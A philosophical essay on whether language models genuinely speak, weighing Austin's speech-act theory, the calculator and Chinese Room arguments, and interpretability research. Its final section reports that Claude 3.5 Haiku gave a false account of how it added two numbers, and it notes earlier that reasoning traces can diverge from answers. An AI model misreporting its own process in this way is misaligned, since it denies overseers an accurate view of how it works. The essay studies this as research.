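# Do language models really speak? Linguistic agency in machines, and the comparison with calculators

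## What speaking involves, and how a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. ChatGPT and its competitors generate text by running such a network repeatedly. Their fluency has revived the question of whether a machine can speak. Descartes thought that no machine could use words to reply sensibly to whatever people said in front of it, and Millière and Buckner (2026) note in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that language models appear to challenge him. But a person who says something normally means it, believes it and can be held to it, and philosophers disagree about whether anything similar is true when a model produces a sentence. This is a disagreement about linguistic agency, which is the capacity to perform acts of one's own by speaking, and not only to produce well-formed sentences.

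It isn't obvious whether language models speak, as a small example will show. Some people argue that a model only carries out operations on symbols, so it doesn't speak, just as a calculator doesn't really add. Others argue that models do speak, because anyone who talks to a chatbot can see it answering questions.

Someone types "What is the capital of France?" to a friend, and the friend types back "Paris". A language model given the same question produces the same word. In both cases the word fits the question, and a reader who takes it at face value ends up with a true belief. Hardly anyone disputes these similarities. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, discusses almost this example and adds that users plan journeys based on such outputs, that they draw the usual inferences from them, such as that Paris is in France, and that the output changes when a user objects. People disagree about whether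 the model *said* that Paris is the capital or only produced a word that a reader can use as if someone had said it.

Philosophers dispute whether language models have minds, so the claim that they don't can't serve as a shared premise. Leighton overstates the agreement in writing that most parties agree that models lack mental states and agency. Among the philosophers in Millière and Buckner's survey, Cappelen and Dever credit models with beliefs and intentions outright, and Lederman and Mahowald are prepared to credit them with intentions if that best explains the models' behavior.

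There is a lot going on in the friend's one word:

- It refers to a city.
- She typed it to inform the person asking, and she expected him to see that this was why she typed it.
- She believes it.
- If it is wrong, he can complain, and she owes him a correction.
- It is clear who "she" is.
- She is a living creature with something to lose, which on the enactive view (that language is an activity of living bodies dealing with one another) is where speech starts.

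A model could have some of these and lack others, and the evidence for each is of a different kind.

### Austin's levels

Saying that a language model "answers" a question already takes a position on whether it speaks. In *How To Do Things with Words*, a series of lectures published in 1962, the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished several acts that a speaker performs at once. People who argue about chatbots still use his terms.

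The most basic act is making noises, or in a chat window, making marks. The second is what Austin calls the phatic act, which is uttering words *as* words of a certain vocabulary, in a construction that conforms to a certain grammar. A monkey that makes a noise indistinguishable from "go" has not performed a phatic act, Austin says, because it does not utter the noise as a word. The third is the rhetic act, which is using the words with a more or less definite sense and reference. The friend, for example, uses "Paris" for the city in France and not for Paris, Texas. A person who reads out a Latin sentence without knowing what the words mean performs the phatic act but not the rhetic act. Together, the three acts make up the locutionary act, which is saying something in the full, ordinary sense.

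The illocutionary act is what a speaker does *in* saying something. Austin's examples include asking or answering a question and giving information, a warning or a verdict. A sentence's meaning doesn't determine which of these the speaker is doing. The meaning of "It is going to charge" may be clear even when it's unclear whether the speaker is warning anybody. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin*, a man promises that he'll be home for dinner and later merely states that he will, which has the same content but a different force. The perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about *by* saying something, as when the friend convinces the person asking, who books a train.

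The model's effects on people's beliefs are weak evidence that it speaks, since a thermometer also affects beliefs and nobody thinks that it has told them anything. The case for a phatic act is stronger, because the model's output matches English as a result of engineers training the network on enormous amounts of English, whereas the monkey's noise matches an English word by accident. Someone could still insist that uttering words *as* words takes a speaker who grasps that they are words. At the next level, the worry is that the model may be in the same position as the reader of Latin, only extraordinarily good at guessing how Latin sentences go on.

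Most of the argument is about the illocutionary act. According to *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025), the general discussion has concentrated on reasons why models can't perform speech acts (as Gubelmann, and Rosen and Dale, argue) or can perform only some of them, such as assertions. In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, Tiehen argues that speech acts require a grasp of other minds, that such a grasp is a causal theory, and that models lack it because they cannot learn or understand causal relations. Each of these claims needs its own defence, and the one about causal relations is partly empirical, since it concerns what trained networks can do.

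However, people already talk about chatbots as if they speak. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) observes that their outputs appear to assert, ask, recommend and warn. Even the common complaint that models "hallucinate" presupposes that some outputs present things as facts and others don't. Williams and Bayne don't infer from this behaviour alone that chatbots are linguistic agents. That caution seems right, since an actor playing a doctor also appears to recommend things without really recommending them.

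Austin held that performing a locutionary act, which is saying something meaningful, generally also involves performing an illocutionary act, such as predicting or commanding. If that held without exception, anyone who granted that a model says something meaningful would have to grant that it performs speech acts too. But exceptions are easy to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* notes that the sentence "You'll be more punctual in the future" can be a prediction, a command or a threat. It can also be none of these. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Speech Acts* point out that we can adequately report that someone said she would be more punctual even if she was only practising lines from a play. A moderate sceptic thinks a model always does roughly the same thing, producing meaningful sentences without performing illocutionary acts.

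### How the model gets to "Paris"

Before a language model processes text, a program cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. The cuts need not fall where a linguist would put them. For example, GPT-4's tokenizer splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*).

The network then turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers. At each layer a mechanism called attention updates the list for every token by mixing in information from other tokens, weighted by how relevant they are. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", this is how the numbers for "it" come to carry information about the class. At the end of the last layer the network gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary:

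P(next token | previous tokens)

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is". The following numbers are invented, and a real model spreads its probability over many thousands of tokens.

| Next token | Probability | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.80 | 0.982 |
| the | 0.08 | 0.010 |
| a | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| located | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| Lyon | 0.02 | 0.001 |

At this step, the network computes only the distribution. A separate, simple procedure then picks the token. It can always take the most probable one, which gives "Paris", or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, in which case "Lyon" comes up one time in fifty. Users or operators can also change a setting called temperature, or T. The procedure raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 0.5, this squares each probability before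 rescaling, and "Lyon" drops to about one time in 1,600.

The program appends the selected token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. If a full stop after "Paris" has probability 0.70 (also an invented figure), the two-token continuation "Paris." has probability 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56. The program keeps adding tokens in this way until the network produces a marker for the end of the reply.

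The random draw poses a problem for treating the output as the model's word. When an unlucky draw yields "Lyon", the network's activity up to that point is exactly the same as when the draw yields "Paris". The friend might also type "Lyon" by mistake, but we can ask her what she meant, and we expect that she meant something before the slip. The procedure described above leaves open whether there is anything comparable inside the network.

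The probabilities come from training. In pre-training, engineers run the network over text from books, websites and code, often trillions of words, and at each point they score the probability it gave to the token that came next. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. With the invented numbers, the penalty is −ln 0.80, or about 0.22, if the text continues with "Paris", and −ln 0.02, or about 3.9, if it continues with "Lyon". An algorithm then adjusts the network's internal weights slightly to reduce the penalty. The resulting base model is good at continuing text but bad at conversation. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with "What is the capital of Spain?", because quiz sheets list one question after another.

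In post-training, engineers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on example prompts with good responses, and then on people's rankings of competing outputs. This makes helpful and honest-looking text more probable. The most advanced models are also trained to write a "reasoning trace" before the final reply. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the content and logical validity of these traces can be surprisingly uncorrelated with whether the final answer is correct, so the traces are poor evidence of the thinking, if any, behind the answer.

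So the assistant answers "Paris" partly because people preferred correct replies, and it apologizes after a correction for a similar reason. Leighton explains that when a user points out a mistake, the model tends to admit it and correct its answer because raters rewarded that pattern. The same mistake may come back in a new conversation.

Memory features address this fairly literally, with a program that stores text from earlier sessions and adds it to the model's input. Leighton doubts that this makes much difference, since retrieving an old statement isn't the same as treating it as a commitment one must now defend or withdraw.

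Tools change more, because an outside program can run a search query that the model produces and paste the result into the text. "Paris" may then come from a page the program has just fetched. Developers call a model combined with tools and memory an "agent". The model still produces its text one token at a time, but the text it works from now includes newly retrieved information about the world.

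### Three readings of "in substance"

Does the model speak in substance, or only in appearance? People who argue about this often have different things in mind.

One reading requires the same inner causes as human speech. The friend typed "Paris" because of a memory and a wish to be helpful, both in a human brain. Taken strictly, this reading rules out any computer, however good, and it is hard to see why it should interest anyone who hasn't already decided whether machines can speak.

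On a more permissive reading, speaking requires the right functional organisation, whatever the system is made of. The system must have internal states that play the role beliefs and intentions play in the friend. Matching a person's behaviour isn't enough. Ned Block made this point in 1981 with an imaginary machine, now usually called Blockhead, that holds a flawless conversation by looking up replies that a huge team of people stored in advance. Most philosophers agree that Blockhead would not be intelligent. Language models aren't literally Blockheads, since they demonstrably produce text that was not in their training data and their capacity to memorise is limited, but this doesn't show that they have the organisation that speech needs.

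On the remaining reading, speaking depends on having standing in a social practice. Austin compares kicking a wall with kicking a goal. The leg may move in the same way, but only a game makes the kick a goal. Perhaps words likewise count as saying something only if others can treat them as a move that somebody has to answer for. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, finds that responsibility for a chatbot's apparent speech acts seems to belong best to the chatbot itself, and concludes that either these machines don't speak or we need to broaden our notion of responsibility. Leighton thinks that models take part in the practice without being full members of it. On this view, they are sensitive to the norms of conversation, because they adjust when users challenge them, but they are not responsible under those norms, because they don't own what they put forward.

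These readings differ in the cases they cover. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Austin, a ship's purser officiates at a wedding in place of the captain. The purser has human inner causes and a normal human mind, but he cannot marry the couple because he lacks the standing. If a town's bylaws made the slip from a parking machine an official demand for payment, the slip would have standing, while the machine would have almost nothing inside it (though one could reasonably call the town the speaker). A silicon system with working counterparts of belief and intention, running in a locked room where nobody reads its output, would have the organisation without human causes or standing. The only combination that seems impossible is human inner causes without the organisation, since copying the causes would also copy the organisation.

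Leighton sensibly proposes asking in what sense models take part in language, rather than whether they "really" speak. His basic test is whether a system can take up what others say, repair misunderstandings and respond to correction. But this test concerns what a system does in conversation, so we can't use it to find out what happens inside the network.

Whether a model feels anything is another question. Millière and Buckner note that even if a system has some limited agency, it doesn't follow that it is conscious. Some accounts of speech nevertheless link agency to consciousness. Leighton's does to some extent, since he holds that being responsible for one's words depends on a self-conscious relation to them. If such self-consciousness has to be felt, then on his account a model can't be responsible for its words without feeling something.

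### Borrowed meaning, and evidence from inside the network

A road sign that reads "Paris 40 km" is about Paris only because people put up signs and read them in a certain way, so its meaning is derived. Original meaning does not depend on anyone's use or interpretation, and thoughts are the standard candidate for having it. There is a good case that a model's "Paris" has at least derived meaning, since the model learned from text by people who were writing about the city. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, whom Leighton discusses, disagree and hold that the outputs are literally meaningless. According to Millière and Buckner, Emma Borg grants that the words have their usual content, by deference to the people who use the language, but denies that the model has any original meaning of its own.

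Human speech also has derived meaning. The friend didn't invent the name "Paris", and when she says it, it too stands for the city because a community uses it that way. If she contributes something that the sign does not, it is the thought behind the word.

Researchers can look for something similar behind a model's words, mainly by probing, which reads information out of a network's internal activity, and by intervening, which changes that activity to see whether the output changes. For example, the right verb after "The keys to the cabinet" is "are", although the nearest noun is singular. To find out whether a network keeps track of the subject's number, researchers record its activity at some layer on many sentences and train a simple classifier, the probe, to tell singular subjects from plural ones. If the probe also succeeds on sentences it was not trained on, the activity at that layer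 contains information about the subject's number.

The network may contain information about grammatical number without using it, though. So researchers also erase that information, leave the rest as intact as they can, and see whether verbs still agree with their subjects. Lasri and colleagues found in 2022 that this erasure directly impaired agreement, which is strong evidence that the network was using the information.

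Mistakes allow a sharper test. Suppose the subject is singular but the network produces a plural verb. If the probe reads "plural" at that point, and pushing the activity towards "singular" corrects the verb, the network seems to have had the subject's number wrong and acted on the error. Millière and Buckner call this defeasible evidence of misrepresentation, provided that someone first says what the internal state is for, typically by pointing to how training selected it. Otherwise the experiment has only found a part that affects the output, and such a part can't be right or wrong about anything.

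## The argument that a language model is only a larger calculator

A pocket calculator displays 500 when someone keys in 25 × 20, and few people think that it knows anything about numbers. Sceptics about chatbots often start from there and reason as follows:

1. A calculator displays correct sums, but it does not add as a person adds.
2. A language model carries out the same kind of operation on a larger scale.
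3. So a language model displays correct sentences, but it does not speak.

Inframethodology's blog post *Electronic Articulators* argues that a paper bag doesn't do addition when someone puts in two apples and then two more, even though it ends up holding four. The post treats an electronic calculator as a more complicated device of the same sort. It then describes three bags of paper slips, one of names, one of phrases like "wants to be a" and one of professions. Drawing a slip from each bag produces a sentence that makes sense, but the bags can't write. On this view, ChatGPT joins up words much as a calculator keeps count.

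The qualification "as a person adds" weakens the argument. A calculator doesn't add in the way a person does, who may count on her fingers or remember a table from school. But it follows only that a language model doesn't speak in the way a person does, and hardly anyone thinks it does. To conclude that the model doesn't speak, the sceptic has to claim that a calculator doesn't add at all, and give a reason that also holds for language models. The example of the bags gives little support for this. Four names, three phrases and four professions make 48 sentences, and which one comes out doesn't depend on what anybody asked, whereas a calculator's display and a model's reply both depend on the input.

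### Why a calculator might not add

Ludwig Wittgenstein asked in his *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics* whether a calculating machine calculates. Raleigh, in *Wittgenstein's Remarks on Technology and Mental Mechanisms*, discusses the passage alongside Wittgenstein's other remarks on machines. Wittgenstein imagines a calculating machine that came into existence by accident. An animal walks over its keys, and the machine produces the product of 25 and 20. He concludes that people must also use the signs outside mathematics, "in mufti" (in civilian clothes), for there to be mathematics rather than only a game with marks. People who multiply 25 by 20, for example, also count chairs and pay bills.

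This reflects a worry about what makes any response correct. Wittgenstein considers a pianola, a piano that plays itself from holes punched in a paper roll. A pianola in bad condition may turn the holes into hisses and bangs. We can call this a malfunction only if we already know what the holes should produce, and we can't learn that from the mechanism, which obeys the laws of physics even when it hisses. On Raleigh's reading, "1002" is the right continuation from 1000 under the order "+2" partly because people have a practice of counting that has a purpose and in which they accept correction.

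This is an awkward ground for doubting machines in particular, because Wittgenstein also imagines a *human* calculating machine, someone trained to nod at every valid step in a proof and shake his head at every mistake, who might be "perfectly imbecile" otherwise. His having a human brain makes no difference. Wittgenstein wrote in the *Blue Book* that "a machine thinks" seems somehow nonsensical, as if one had asked whether the number 3 has a colour. Nyiri, in *Wittgenstein and the Problem of Machine Consciousness*, takes this to mean that the issue is one of grammar, which no discovery about machines could settle. But in the *Philosophical Investigations* Wittgenstein allows us to say that something thinks if it is a human being or behaves like one, and Raleigh concludes that he was open to the idea of a thinking machine, provided it fitted into human life richly enough. An ordinary office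 calculator also differs from the accidental one, because people put its results on invoices and complain when they are wrong. Wittgenstein's case therefore seems to show at most that a calculator doesn't calculate all by itself.

In *Machines and the Mental*, Fred Dretske (1985) held that even the most sophisticated computers lack something essential to a rational agent, because what their symbols mean has no effect on what they do. The digits on a display mean numbers to us, but the machine's circuits respond only to physical differences such as voltages. How we interpret a circuit does not change its behavior. Suppose a circuit gives a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. An engineer who reads "high" as 1 and "low" as 0 will call it an AND gate, because it gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. An engineer who reads the voltages the other way round will call it an OR gate,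 because it gives 0 only when both inputs are 0.

Dretske thought that computers lack causal connections between their symbols and the things the symbols stand for. A person's word "dog" is linked to dogs by the sight and sound of them, whereas a line of code stating that dogs are animals has no such link. *Why Isn’t My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (Hauser and Rapaport, 2005) reproduces a 1991 debate in which Larry Hauser disputes this argument. He points out that someone blind from birth can know that fire engines are red, and that it would be absurd if most of the words in Helen Keller's books had meant little or nothing to her. Nobody sees or touches the number two, either. Meaning two by "2" may require being able to apply the numeral to pairs of things, as in counting, but Hauser thinks a calculator has enough of a connection because it can count key presses and the number of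 times it has gone round a loop.

If he is right, Dretske's objection is weakest for numerals and stronger for words like "dog". That is an odd result for anyone who wants to argue from calculators to language models, since a model trained only on text might lack something that the calculator has.

Hauser believes that his calculator, which he names Cal, really calculates. He looks for a standard that Cal fails and then checks whether people meet it. If adding requires consciousness, for example, then nobody can verify that anyone else adds. He takes more seriously the suggestion that nothing can add unless it can also do many other things. But if a laptop runs exactly Cal's procedure, it seems strange to say that the laptop adds and Cal doesn't, just because the laptop could also be doing something else. Hauser also argues that calculating is a kind of thinking, so Cal thinks. In the same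 exchange, Rapaport replies that this is true only in a weak and unexciting sense of "thinking".

That reply doesn't cast doubt on Cal's ability to add, and the sceptic can't easily appeal to Cal's narrowness instead. Having only one skill may be the most intuitive reason for denying that a calculator adds, but it is the reason that applies least well to language models, because the same model translates, summarises and writes code.

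### The Chinese Room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, gives a reason that would apply to every program, however wide its range. He says that his adding machine understands "exactly nothing", and that people who say it knows how to add are speaking metaphorically, because tools are extensions of our own purposes. His main target was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. People who are asked whether he ate it say no, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's program could answer such questions in the same way, and supporters of what Searle calls strong AI held that it literally understood the stories.

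Searle imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read. A rulebook in English tells him which shapes to hand out in response to the shapes that come in. Unknown to him, the people outside call the incoming shapes "stories" and "questions", and what he hands back "answers". After some practice his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He has done everything that a computer does in running the program, so he concludes that the computer doesn't understand either. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, the underlying principle is that syntax (rules about the forms of symbols) doesn't suffice for semantics (meaning).

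Someone could in principle run a language model by doing its multiplications with pencil and paper. At one multiplication a second, a network with 100 billion weights would take more than 3,000 years to produce a single token. Searle could fairly answer that speed doesn't matter. Still, it is hard to be confident about what would or wouldn't be present in a process that nobody can picture.

The best-known objection, which Searle calls the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise all of it and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. Some defenders say that the man would then contain two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle replies that the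 English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He adds that his critics have no reason to credit the system with understanding except that its outputs are right, and he disputes that right outputs are enough.

He is right about that last point, but his step from the man to the system has a gap. Suppose the man memorises a strong chess program, written in a code that hides its purpose. The moves he works out by following it might easily beat him in a game he plays knowingly. So the system he has memorised can have an ability that he doesn't have as a player, even though all of it is inside him. Understanding may not be like chess, though. The Chinese Room does show that whoever carries out the steps need not understand the conversation. But people who think that ChatGPT speaks don't think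 that its chips do the speaking, and whether the organisation of the steps could amount to understanding is still open.

### What a machine has in its own right

Gualtiero Piccinini, a philosopher who works on computation, holds that a calculator computes whether or not anyone is watching. On his account, a mechanism computes if its function is to turn some physical states into others by a rule, where the rule depends only on differences between the states and nobody has to interpret them. Searle later took the opposite view. As course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi summarise it, he came to hold that even syntax isn't intrinsic to physics, and that observers read it into physical things. (Alva Noë, a philosopher of mind, goes further still and claims that computers do nothing at all.)

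Piccinini seems to have the stronger argument. Someone who doesn't know what 4,817 × 263 is can find out from a calculator but not from a brick, because she would already need the answer to interpret the brick as giving it. So part of what the calculator does doesn't depend on her interpretation, though that part may be less than adding. One engineer may call a circuit AND while another calls the same circuit OR. Piccinini's account captures what the circuit does to voltages, but it doesn't follow that the circuit means AND rather than OR. Calculators add if adding only requires a reliable procedure for turning numerals into the right numerals. If adding requires meaning numbers by the numerals, then whether calculators add depends on whether an artefact can have original meaning.

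None of the main parties rules out original meaning in a machine merely because it is an artefact. Searle says that only a machine could think, since brains are machines, and that a different machine could think if it had the same causal powers. But he denies that running a program is ever enough. Dretske's position allows for original meaning in a machine with the right connections to the world. Daniel Dennett rejected the contrast between original and derived meaning. He thought people don't have original meaning of Searle's kind either, because natural selection shaped our minds much as designers shape a machine.

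Another proposal is that selection can *produce* meaning. Raleigh mentions that Ruth Millikan offered her theory of content as an answer to the problem Wittgenstein raised with cases like the pianola. Roughly, she holds that an inner state has its content because of what it, or the system that uses it, was selected to do. On this view, the difference between working and malfunctioning doesn't depend on anybody interpreting the mechanism.

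A calculator's internal states get their meaning from its designers, who decided which voltages would stand for which digits. The engineers who train a language model don't decide which pattern of activity will carry the information that a subject is plural, and researchers have to look for it afterwards. A sceptic can answer that people wrote the training text and chose the training objective, so the meaning is still borrowed, only less directly. But parents and teachers choose much of what a child practises, and we don't conclude that the child's thoughts have only borrowed meaning. Coming from other people's purposes doesn't seem to be enough to make meaning borrowed.

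### "Just" predicting text

The claim that a language model is the same kind of thing as a calculator usually rests on a description of how the model works. Both devices do arithmetic on numbers that stand for something else, but it does not follow that this is all a model does.

Millière and Buckner call one version of this argument the redescription fallacy. The argument is that because engineers pretrain models to reduce their error in predicting the next token, predicting tokens is all the models do, so they can't, for example, reason. Millière and Buckner find two mistakes in it. The less serious one is to overlook post-training, since a determined sceptic will say that a post-trained model still only gives probabilities to tokens. The more serious one is to treat the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. Natural selection favours animals that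 leave descendants, but bats do more than reproduce. Similarly, a network trained only to predict text may become able to translate or solve mathematical problems, because these abilities help with prediction.

Treating every surprising ability as a deep one would be just as hasty. Millière and Buckner point out that a model's plausible chess moves are not very mysterious if its training data contained thousands of games. Researchers have to study a trained network to find out what it does.

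Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, attack a looser form of the inference, which they call the "just an X" fallacy. They quote several commentators who call language models "autocomplete on steroids" or something similar. Even if a model can be described as autocomplete, saying that it is *just* autocomplete adds a claim, usually without argument. Michael Jordan is a basketball player but not just a basketball player, and a van Gogh is both pigment suspended in oil and a work of art.

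They then consider a stronger version, which adds the premise that the features that make a model a text predictor fully explain everything it does. They first object that nobody knows how to show this, either for language models or for brains. Their second objection is a dilemma about what "everything it does" covers. If it includes understanding and answering questions, the sceptic has admitted what he set out to deny. If it doesn't, he has begged the question by assuming that models don't understand or answer.

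The sceptic can avoid the dilemma by describing the facts in neutral terms. Both sides agree that certain strings appear on the screen after certain other strings, and that some inputs change the output in certain ways. He can propose that the arithmetic explains all of this, and argue that since nothing is left to explain, there is no reason to add that the model answers anyone. This argument doesn't assume its conclusion, though it may still be wrong.

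The sceptic's difficulty is that a complete explanation at one level doesn't exclude facts at another. In principle, physics could account for every movement of a van Gogh on its way to the auction room without mentioning that it is a painting, but the bidding makes no sense to someone who doesn't know that it is one. So the sceptic needs to show that talk of answering, meaning and believing adds nothing to our understanding of what models do, as talk of desires adds nothing to our understanding of a paper bag, and he can't show this by pointing out that models run on arithmetic.

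### The same argument about neurons

The argument that a language model is only a larger calculator would also imply that people produce correct sentences but don't speak. A single neuron in a dish fires when someone stimulates it, without meaning anything by it, and a brain does the same kind of thing on a larger scale, with some 86 billion neurons.

An argument that models don't speak because of their underlying mechanism would also apply to people, who do speak. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, draws this parallel in response to the description of models as "stochastic parrots", systems that stitch words together by probability without reference to meaning. He says that may be what models do "at bottom", but what humans do "at bottom" is fire neurons, and almost everyone agrees that the firing of neurons yields meaning. He leaves open whether stochastic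 parroting could yield it too.

The sceptic should accept that the comparison with neurons shows this form of argument to be invalid, but the comparison gives no reason to think that language models speak. A weather simulation also performs an enormous number of multiplications, and nobody thinks it speaks. In the human case, we have independent grounds for thinking that the large-scale process amounts to speech, because each of us knows what it is to mean something, and other people are built like us and live as we do. With a language model, we have its outputs and what we can find out about its internal workings.

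Another answer appears in the comments under *Electronic Articulators*. A reader asks whether brains think, and adds that cognitive science is looking for exactly that, a mechanical explanation of human abilities. The reply is that it may be unclear whether *brains* think, but *people* certainly do, and it is people who bear responsibility. On this view, the speaker is the person rather than the neurons, so comparing neurons with a network's multiplications is irrelevant. A defender of language models would have to find something that relates to the network as a person relates to a brain. This is a better challenge than the calculator argument, and it doesn't depend on a comparison with calculators.

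### A machine that only looks things up

Blockhead, Ned Block's imaginary machine that looks up its replies in a table, produces fluent output by a process that is plainly wrong. All the wit in its replies belongs to the people who wrote the entries. The table would need an entry for every sensible conversation up to some length. With only ten sensible choices for each word, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations of a hundred words, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which common estimates put at about 10⁸⁰. The example still works because Block only needs the machine to be conceivable.

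Unlike Blockhead, language models produce new text and have limited memory, but these differences may not separate them from simpler devices, including calculators. The bags of paper slips can also produce a sentence that nobody has ever written. And a calculator, like a language model, isn't a lookup table. If it accepts numbers of up to eight digits, it can carry out 10¹⁶ additions, and it stores hardly any of them because it applies one short procedure again and again.

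More telling evidence comes from changing one part of a system and seeing what else changes. The entries in a lookup table are independent, so altering one affects only the conversation it covers. If a network handles many sentences through one shared internal state, altering that state should affect all of them in a predictable way. Erasing information about grammatical number does affect verbs in this way. Millière and Buckner also cite work that traces agreement between subjects and verbs to particular circuits, which are the parts of a network that cause a given behaviour. Other researchers have found circuits for sentences like "What did she buy?", in which "what" belongs with a later verb.

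In one experiment that Millière and Buckner describe, Ahuja and colleagues trained models only on text in which the verb was right next to its subject. The models still got agreement right in new sentences where many words separated the two, which a table of remembered sentences would not have contained. The result shows that the models had learned something general about English grammar, but it leaves open whether they mean anything by the sentences they produce.

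Many sceptics now hold a position between these extremes. They grant that models don't just repeat stored text, but claim that models succeed only on cases close enough to their training examples. Millière and Buckner think there is some evidence for this, since a superficial change in the wording of a task can make performance drop sharply. A model may also do well on a test because the questions were in its training data, or because some surface feature correlates with the right answers. To rule out these explanations, researchers need new questions and careful controls, and should preferably also study how the model produces its answers.

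The collapses prove less than they seem to. Cappelen and Dever warn against what they call the performance–existence fallacy, treating poor performance as evidence that an ability is missing altogether. Children give irrelevant answers and make things up, and adults remember events that never happened, but nobody doubts that they can speak.

Rapaport is less troubled by cases like Block's. He argues that whether we *take* a language model to be intelligent matters more than what intelligence really is, and that the inner processing may not matter as long as the output is indistinguishable from a person's. That is reasonable if the concern is how people will treat chatbots, since they will trust or distrust what they read however it was produced. It doesn't work for linguistic agency, because Block's machine would pass any test consisting only of conversation without saying anything of its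 own. The calculator argument is therefore right that output alone, good or bad, can't settle whether a language model speaks.

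## How a calculator and a language model add two numbers

The calculator argument is that a language model carries out the same kind of operation as a calculator, only on a larger scale. Researchers can check this directly for addition, because engineers know how a calculator gets from 36 + 59 to 95, and a team at the AI company Anthropic has traced the same sum through one of its models.

### An adder

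A simple adder works in binary, where the columns stand for 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. (Many pocket calculators code each decimal digit separately, but the principle is the same.) In binary, 36 is 100100 and 59 is 111011. Each column has a small circuit that receives one digit from each number, plus any carry from the column to its right. It outputs 1 if exactly one or all three of these are 1, and 0 otherwise. It passes on a carry if at least two of them are 1.

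| Column | Digit of 36 | Digit of 59 | Carry in | Result | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 16 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 32 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 64 | – | – | 1 | 1 | 0 |

From the bottom up, the results give 1011111, which is 64 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1, or 95.

Engineers chose this rule before anyone built the circuit, and their choice also determines what counts as a fault. Suppose the wire that takes the carry to the last column breaks and always delivers 0. The circuit now outputs 0011111, or 31, though it still gets every sum below 64 right. The 31 is a mistake only because the engineers were building an adder. As with Wittgenstein's pianola, the mechanism alone doesn't make this a malfunction.

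### Two paths to 95

Nobody wrote a rule for addition into Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, so researchers had to look for its method after training. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using a technique from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues). Single neurons tend to take part in many unrelated tasks, which makes their activity hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for part of the network, made of 30 million simpler units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. For a given prompt, the researchers could then draw a graph of how features increased or reduced the activity of other features, through to the answer.

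The graph for 36 + 59 contains two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding something near 57 activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other path determines the last digit. A feature that responds to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

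The estimates of 57 and 92 are both slightly off, but the rough path only has to be accurate enough to rule out 85 and 105. The last-digit feature works like an entry in a memorised table, and many people also know 6 + 9 by heart. But as Lindsey and colleagues describe it, the graph has no step that corresponds to carrying the one.

The graph describes the substitute, not Haiku itself, so the researchers also intervened on Haiku. They had found the same last-digit feature active in a list of academic citations. To predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model has to add 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers swapped the feature for one that responds to two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This fits the idea that the feature supplies the last digit, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. The experiment is good evidence for the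 last-digit path, but it didn't test the rough path. Unlike the model, a calculator never has to work out that a citation requires addition.

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the technique has serious limits. It gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from the successes. Even in those cases, the graphs capture a small fraction of what goes on in the model. The substitute also leaves out the attention mechanism, so the graphs don't explain why information moves from one token to another. The safest conclusion is that Haiku gets to 95 at least partly this way.

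### What the model writes about its method

The researchers then asked Haiku for the sum in one word, and afterwards asked how it had found the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but the graph for this longer prompt had the same features leading to 95 as the earlier graph.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how models learn. A model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learns to do sums through adjustments that make correct answers more probable, so its explanation need not match its method. The reply shows that 95 is correct, but it gives a false account of how the model got that answer. People can make the same mistake. Someone who adds prices by rounding them might still recite the schoolbook method if a child asked how she did it.

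The graph started from the answer rather than the explanation, so it shows that the explanation is wrong but not how the model produced the explanation. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model produces its explanation in a separate computation after it has produced the answer. That computation may not use whatever led to the answer, or it may use it without mentioning it, and the transcript looks the same in both cases.

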